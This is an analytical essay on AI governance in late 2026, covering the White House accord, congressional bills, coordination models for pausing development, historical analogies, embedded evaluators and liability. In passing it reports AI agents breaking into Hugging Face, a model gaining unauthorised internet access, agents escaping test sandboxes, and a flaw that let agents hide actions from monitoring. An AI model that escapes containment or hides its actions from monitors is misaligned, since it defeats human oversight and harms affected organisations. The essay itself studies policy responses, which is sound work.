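In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and admitted that the company did not yet know how to design it. That spring, Gizmodo observed that OpenAI was asking for regulation while continuing to roll out GPT-4. OpenAI was still asking for public oversight on September 9, 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

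Five days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would have given AI companies a duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

President Trump preferred what he called self-policing. On September 29, he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among its terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's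 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord gained some deadlines on December 3, when officials met representatives of the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord. Making specific people responsible by a set date is better than a general promise, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor who finds a serious danger has no legal power to stop a release.

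Several American states have imposed their own duties, as Tam explains in *United States*, a guide for businesses. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require an annual independent audit, but only from 2028, so officials cannot yet rely on it as a safeguard.

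The European Commission has had the power to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and it has made its first requests for information. The British government's update on AI in early September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and within a month American legislators had several serious proposals for regulating AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

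| Bill | Who would test the models | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

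Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Even if it became law in January 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until the middle of 2028.

In late November, Amodei again proposed an AI safety law and slower development. Within hours, on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. It also proposes common standards for all developers. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* reported that, unlike Amodei, they did not mention legislation or government action. This omission does not prove that OpenAI had withdrawn its September request, but a reader of the November essay alone would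 not know who was supposed to enforce the standards.

### Handing over the job, or arguing about whose it is

A person has handed over responsibility if she does less because she thinks someone else is managing the danger, and would do more if she learned that they weren't. People who disagree about who should regulate, however, may all know that nobody is doing it. The two situations can be hard for an observer to tell apart, because in both everyone says that someone else should act.

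Much of what happened in 2026 was disagreement about the government's role. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules knowing that the United States lacked them. Trump knew that the companies had asked for a larger government role, but he offered them a voluntary accord. Unlike the four people in the laboratory example, who were confident because of one another, Amodei and Altman said publicly that the existing arrangements were inadequate.

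Some members of Congress competed for authority over AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own authority. This differs from a case where no one acts because everyone assumes someone else will. A dispute over authority may also delay action for a while, but the remedy is to settle who is in charge rather than to persuade people that they have a duty to act.

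A danger can also go unmanaged because a well-meant rule misses it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it, even though nobody involved had left the problem to anyone else.

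The White House accord is closer to a real handover, because the administration left companies a task it could have tried to take on itself. It did so openly and knows whom it is relying on, so this is delegation, as when an airline hires a maintenance firm. The bystander problem would arise if officials treated the signatures as proof that the risk was under control. Investors, customers and foreign governments could make the same mistake when they hear that every signatory has an external auditor. To avoid it, they would need to ask what the auditor had examined and what would happen if the auditor objected.

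### Other reasons for doing nothing

Even where nobody acts, people may have reasons that have nothing to do with relying on others. Suppose an employee of a developer could prevent a disaster by insisting on a test that would delay a product. Let p be the chance of the disaster if nobody deals with the danger, m the chance that someone else is already dealing with it, B the value she places on preventing the disaster, and c what insisting would cost her. She insists if

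p × (1 − m) × B > c

With B at 1,000, three quite different employees would keep quiet.

| Why she keeps quiet | p | m | c | Value of acting | Value if she learns nobody else is dealing with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves it to others | 10% | 90% | 20 | 10 | 100, so she acts |
| She finds it too costly | 10% | 0% | 200 | 100 | 100, so she keeps quiet |
| She thinks the risk is small | 1% | 0% | 20 | 10 | 10, so she keeps quiet |

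All three behave the same way until they learn that nobody else is managing the risk. Then only the employee who was relying on others changes her mind. A fourth employee may believe her work makes the technology safer than it would be without her. Learning that nobody else is managing the risk would give her even more reason to stay.

Competitive pressure explains the behavior of AI company leaders better than reliance on others does. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that most of the best practices for AI safety are basic ideas that people have known from the start, and that someone has to enforce them because companies under competitive pressure don't adopt them. This could happen even if everyone knew who was responsible for managing the risk. The paper cites Greenblatt's tentative estimates that the risk of AI takeover is about 45% if the world makes roughly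 its present effort, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, and about 7% with a slowdown and a strong, enforced international agreement. These numbers are one person's guesses, and known practices may be inadequate for much more capable systems.

Altman and Brockman's essay fits the same explanation. According to Punto Informatico, it argues that without shared standards, a single company must make safety decisions that could put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. A pause in training delays new models and reduces income. Gizmodo made a related point in 2023, that a company's voluntary pause would benefit rivals that kept working. Cost cannot be the full explanation, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some of it when they paused parts of their work in 2026. They seem willing to accept delays of weeks, but neither has shown that it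 would accept a delay of years.

Other people do little because they think the danger is modest. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work and to trust new tools with dangerous tasks. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They doubt that AI will escape human control, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who can build powerful models.

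Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defences against misuse to be downstream of the model. A model cannot detect whether the person asking for a persuasive email is a marketer or a thief, whereas an email provider can look for signs of fraud. Some of the experts in the Delphi study wanted most defences in the model instead, because a safeguard there protects everyone who uses it. Both sides have reasons for their view, and Narayanan and Kapoor are not relying on others out of habit. But misuse could go unaddressed if developers left it to email providers while the providers assumed that developers had dealt with it.

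Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Those incidents are evidence against the idea that companies will keep powerful systems away from dangerous tasks until they can control them, though people did notice the breaches and respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A belief that the risk is small also cannot explain the behaviour of executives who, like Amodei, say it is large. In AP's report, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' own account of their plans to Russian roulette. Either these executives do not quite believe their own warnings, or they have another reason to continue.

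AI companies that warn about the technology usually justify building it by saying that their participation helps. Anthropic says that careful developers should not leave the frontier to careless ones, and OpenAI says in its November essay that competition prevents a concentration of power. This reasoning explains why someone might fear a technology and work on it harder than ever. But a company with billions of dollars at stake would be likely to say this anyway, so the statement alone is weak evidence of its motive.

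### How to tell the explanations apart

The simplest test would be to ask people before a release who has checked a particular danger and what that person did. Anyone who names a colleague or regulator who never looked was mistakenly relying on them, while anyone who says nobody has checked must have another reason for keeping quiet. But people's explanations of their own silence are unreliable, as the seizure experiment showed.

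An experiment would be more convincing. A large developer could tell a random half of its teams, truthfully, that nobody outside the team would test their product for a certain hazard. If those teams then did much more testing than the others, the others had been leaving the testing to someone else. If they did no more, a more likely explanation would be that teams lacked time or money, or thought the risk was low. To find out which, the company could give some teams extra time and money for safety work and show others new evidence of danger.

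The incidents of summer 2026 were a poor test because they changed several beliefs at once. They showed that AI agents could do more damage than many people had thought and that the existing checks had failed. The companies involved also faced more serious consequences for carelessness, since they had to answer to customers and legislators. Any of these changes could have led to the pauses that followed.

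The deadlines in the White House accord may allow a cleaner comparison. An external auditor's arrival does not immediately make the technology less dangerous or a company's rivals more careful, so if the company's own staff then run fewer tests or raise fewer objections, they are probably leaving the job to the auditor. If their effort stays low until a law binds every competitor and then rises, cost was probably holding them back. Outsiders could see the difference only if companies disclosed how much testing they do.

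## What makes one developer's caution change what others do

When a careful developer holds back, its rivals still create most of the risk, so the effect of its caution depends largely on whether they change too. Rivals are more likely to change if they can see and believe the developer's restraint, if some of them would follow once enough others had, and if the developer has something they cannot easily replace. If a developer raises the alarm instead, the warning is most useful when a particular person or body has to act on it.

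### How many others have to stop first

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how riots, strikes and similar events spread. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 5 joins once five others have.

Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to stop building a dangerous system, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must stop before it will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first developer stops without waiting for anyone, then the developer with a threshold of 1 stops, then the one with a threshold of 2, until all ten have stopped. If the developer with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first would still stop, but the other nine would carry on because each needs at least two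 others to stop first.

| Thresholds of the ten developers | How many stop |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and one that never stops | 9 |

The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, but an observer would probably call the first a responsible industry and the second a reckless one with a single eccentric. So if one company pauses and nobody follows, we can't conclude that the rest would never pause. In the second group, any of the other nine companies could set off the whole sequence of pauses by lowering its threshold to 1.

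The number of developers matters too. Suppose there are n of them, and each threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. Of the nⁿ possible lists of thresholds, (n + 1)^(n−1) lead everyone to stop, so the chance of that is 75% with two developers, 59% with three, 41% with five and 24% with ten. Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI companies, so these figures only illustrate how quickly unanimity becomes unlikely as the number of developers grows. If any one developer could cause the harm alone, it may not be prevented even when nine out of ten stop.

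Granovetter's model also leaves out time. A company's board may need months to decide whether to join a rival's pause in development, and by then the rival may have resumed.

### Promising to stop if others do

Two developers with thresholds of 1 both keep working, because each will stop only after the other does. They can solve this with conditional commitments, which are promises to hold back if named others do the same. Each can make the promise while still working, and once both have made it, they stop together.

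This would also get the second group of ten to stop, even though nobody in it wanted to be second. Suppose each developer promises to stop if the number of others making the same promise reaches its threshold. Even the most demanding developer needs only nine others, so if all ten promise, all ten stop.

A conditional commitment removes the risk of stopping alone. In the earlier example of two companies, a company that was careful alone got 0, so caution made sense only if it was more than 67% sure that its rival would be careful too. With a conditional commitment, it gets 10 if the rival makes the same promise and 4 if the rival doesn't. Because it never gets 0, it can make the promise without any confidence that the rival will agree.

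An agreement to stop requires each company to trust that its rival will keep its word. Suppose a company would gain 10 by keeping the agreement, 12 by secretly carrying on while its rival stopped, and only 4 if the rival found out and started again. If v is the chance of discovery, cheating brings 12(1 − v) + 4v on average, which is more than 10 whenever v is below 25%. If undetected cheating brought 20 instead of 12, that threshold would rise to 62.5%. The more valuable the lead, the better the inspections must be, and they must uncover cheating before it produces a decisive advantage.

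Inspectors need different access to verify different promises. Outsiders might notice a very large training run because it uses so much computing power, but only someone inside a company could tell whether it was letting an AI model do research on its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, as the main way to verify any promise to slow down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

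Competitors who agree to limit their output may also break competition law. Amodei therefore wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The article adds that he thinks any agreement with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret cheating. Under a proposal that Fudan University summarises, leading laboratories in several countries would likewise pause only together and subject to verification, because one that paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

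A promise that binds only if every developer joins is fragile, since one developer's refusal releases all the others. A developer can make its promise more reliable by requiring only most of its rivals to join, but it must then accept that the rest may pull ahead.

### Making caution less embarrassing

Before a company can promise anything, someone inside it has to suggest slowing down, and that person may worry about looking foolish. Grace proposes several ways to make speaking up easier, most of them based on what fire alarms do for people who are already uneasy.

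Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgement helps one developer's caution change what others do. It is easier to ask colleagues whether they have seen what a new model can do than to announce that AI seems frightening. A survey of researchers' estimates also helps, because people can cite it without having to defend an estimate of their own.

Caution also spreads more easily when people can give a reason for it other than fear. The host of a crowded party during an epidemic can put the drinks outside, so that nervous guests can go out without explaining themselves. Similarly, an engineer who wants to delay a release might find it easier to argue for time to fix security flaws than to say that the model scares her.

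Grace also recommends that people write rules in advance and at a distance from the danger. A dean who requires students to leave their dormitory when an alarm rings does not look frightened, and neither do the students who obey. In the filmed experiment, the people who waited through an alarm left quickly once someone in a vest told them to. Grace imagines a "fire warden" at an AI company who follows the safety analysis of each project and has the authority to make people stop working on it. Individuals can similarly say beforehand what would make them act. If the event then happens, they will at least notice if they are lowering their standards.

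Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. Its staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on later models, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An engineer who waits two weeks is following the rule, so she doesn't have to say she is worried.

Grace's suggestions rest more on reasoning and anecdotes than on controlled tests, and she admits that an authority may be no better than anyone else at judging danger. Alarms can also go off when there is no danger, as dormitory fire alarms do when someone burns toast. Even when rules are written in advance, a company can be tempted to decide that it hasn't crossed a threshold because crossing it would be expensive, as GovAI said of Anthropic's old policy. The person who decides whether a threshold has been crossed should therefore not be someone who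 would suffer from the delay.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was working in New York, wanted to keep such results from Germany. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, and raised the idea of withholding them.

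Enrico Fermi was doing similar experiments at Columbia University. He disliked secrecy and thought a bomb was a remote possibility, but he agreed to delay publication. In March the Columbia physicists sent their results to the *Physical Review* and asked it not to print them yet. By then Joliot-Curie's group had sent its own paper to *Nature*, which published it on March 18.

Szilard's friends asked the French to withhold their next results. The French refused, saying that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press already had some of the news. They also believed in open science and wanted credit for being first. The Columbia group then published as well. In April the French reported that each split released three or four neutrons, and within days two German chemists wrote to their country's military about a possible new explosive.

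Fermi had in effect made a conditional commitment to people who had not made one in return. Secrecy about a scientific fact is also a weakest-link game, because one publication ends it.

Withholding research worked better in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. By that summer the physicist Gregory Breit had arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. An editor could hold a paper back even if its author objected, whereas Szilard had only been able to ask. Fermi, again reluctantly, withheld a measurement showing that graphite might help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain, although historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Americans had stopped publishing on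 fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

### The letter that paused gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment.

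Concern spread, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would add DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique. Cohen also controlled the supply of a small ring of DNA that other laboratories needed to carry foreign genes into bacteria, and he provided it on condition that they did not use it for certain hazardous combinations.

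About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide what should replace the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Grace describes the conference as the result of a gradual escalation that began with a few worried people and met opposition until the end. Lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable for accidents, which seems to have focused their attention. The participants agreed that laboratories should contain more dangerous experiments more securely. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

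| | Fission, 1939 | Gene splicing, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | Szilard, with rivals at least as far ahead | Berg and the inventors of the main technique |
| Who refused | Joliot-Curie's group | Some scientists objected, but none is known to have gone ahead |
| What waiting cost | Credit for a major discovery | A delay of some months that applied to everyone |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody, until the journals did in 1940 | The main source of funding |

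The guidelines had force. In 1977 a group in San Francisco used a piece of DNA before the National Institutes of Health had approved it, and later destroyed the bacteria it had made. Gene splicing turned out to be safer than many had feared, so the pause may not have prevented a disaster, but it did get competitive scientists to wait. It helped that the request was narrow and that they could expect the pause to end at an upcoming meeting. AI developers are harder to restrain this way because they raise money from investors and customers and have no common funder that could withhold it.

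### What developers promised in 2026

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and several chief scientists and company co-founders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a certain level of capability gets built.

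One criticism was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. Granovetter's model offers an answer, because an engineer may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone. However, signing carried little risk for most people and committed nobody to stop. It was probably useful mainly because it let worried employees of rival companies see how many others shared their concern.

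In September, Amodei proposed that every developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. On October 15 it gave office space and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have broadly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that METR can publish without prior approval. METR generally cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic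 has cut too much from a report.

This freedom was uncertain as late as October 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. The evaluators will see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they will have far less access than an employee. One team of six will stay for four months, and another engagement will last six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments,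 so the arrangement could not be used to verify a promise to pause. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms were looser than Altman's pledge.

Both companies also interrupted their work. After a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape their closed environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to join the pause would have had very little time to do so, and could have thought for three weeks after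 the restart that OpenAI was still waiting.

At the end of November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company was using the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and no incident had forced the delay. It also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from developing capabilities to safety and alignment. But its smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

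| Promise or proposal | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would resume training only with better safeguards | It resumed after 11 days, having fixed the flaws it found |
| Anthropic would give outside evaluators the access of employees | Six people from METR have it, with some exclusions |
| OpenAI would match this | Four evaluators have agreed to narrower, temporary access |
| Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks | The delay is still in force |
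| Developers would slow down together | They have no binding agreement |

No public evidence shows that any rival slowed because of these pauses. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, but they suggest that neither Amodei's September essay nor OpenAI's pause had slowed Google. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had already implied that the industry did not need to slow down. A company might have postponed something without announcing it, but other companies can't follow an example they don't know about.

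Outside evaluation did spread. Altman endorsed it immediately, and by the end of September six companies had accepted some form of it in the White House accord. Amodei's essay probably wasn't the only cause, since the summer's incidents likely pushed companies the same way. It makes sense that evaluation spread more readily than slowing down. A company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy, but one that slows down could lose the lead, so companies probably need fewer rivals to go first before they will accept evaluation than before they will slow down.

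### Giving someone the duty to act

Companies and governments can keep a warning from going unanswered by deciding beforehand who must respond.

The simplest step is to name a safety officer for each serious danger, so that engineers know whom to tell. The officer needs direct access to the board and the power to stop a release, or she will be no more effective than an official critic.

Employees must also be able to report concerns without ruining their careers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the uncertainty alone makes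 speaking up riskier for everyone who remains. Unlike the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment, OpenAI's employees have a clear place to report, but they may be afraid to use it. A company could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and a law could protect those who stay within the list.

Auditors can find problems that a company has missed. The Straits Times reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it used in production, but neither nonprofit had verified this.

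An auditor whose income depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent and should not hold shares in the company they examine. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

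Even an independent auditor can only report what the tests show. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that a model's behaviour in a test poorly predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

Liability gives a company a reason to act on an auditor's findings, because the company must pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. It can also turn one developer's caution into a standard for the others. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still held the owner careless, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that adopts a cheap and effective safeguard makes it harder for its rivals to claim that they couldn't have been expected to do the same.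 Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards may therefore carry legal weight even before governments make them compulsory.

Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an average loss of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only that much, so its average loss is $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the benefit to society would average five times that amount. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Victims of smaller disasters might struggle to show which of several companies had caused the harm.

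American law requires the nuclear industry to carry insurance and caps its liability, which speeds up compensation but does not limit the possible damage. Nuclear operators who fail to secure a plant can also be liable for what intruders do. Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. California has already sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judgment against OpenAI could change its rivals' behaviour more than another open letter would.

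### Whether restraint hands the lead to the careless

If a careful developer slows down, a careless one may take the lead. As the total-risk formula showed, this can cancel out the benefit of slowing down, and it is a reasonable worry when competitors are almost level. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would use up half of it in six weeks and the rest in a second such delay, so it could not pause for several years without losing its lead.

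The worry is weaker when rivals depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider, because the developers learn from American models and copy proven methods. The article estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

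These are rough estimates. Holding back a release also does less for safety than slowing development, because the company can still use the model internally. According to the article, limits on computing power or automated research would probably reduce America's lead without eliminating it. The argument also applies only weakly to Google and OpenAI, because they can reach the frontier without following Anthropic.

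A careful developer can also influence its rivals through the people those rivals want to hire. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce, but Amodei is describing his own company's success. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. This influence is probably greatest for a company near the front, so Anthropic has to keep racing to maintain it.

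Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI far smarter than people would take many years to make safe, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

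### Whether public caution is publicity

Companies that warn about their own products also advertise how powerful those products are. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The share sale on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days later. Critics of such calls suspect regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

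A self-interested warning can still be true, but the self-interest is a reason for outsiders to give little weight to statements that require no sacrifice, and more to actions that a company would avoid if it only wanted attention. A six-week delay in a close race is a large sacrifice, though less so if smaller projects make up some of the time. Letting METR publish findings that Anthropic cannot veto is also risky for a newly listed company, because one bad report could lower its share price.

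A rival deciding whether to follow Anthropic needs to know whether its restraint is real and will last, whatever its motives. If publicity rewards caution, other companies have a reason to copy it, which is how Amodei says his strategy should work. But a company that is cautious for its reputation may stop when the reward disappears. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it does so while rivals are releasing better models, those rivals will have much stronger evidence that it means what it says.
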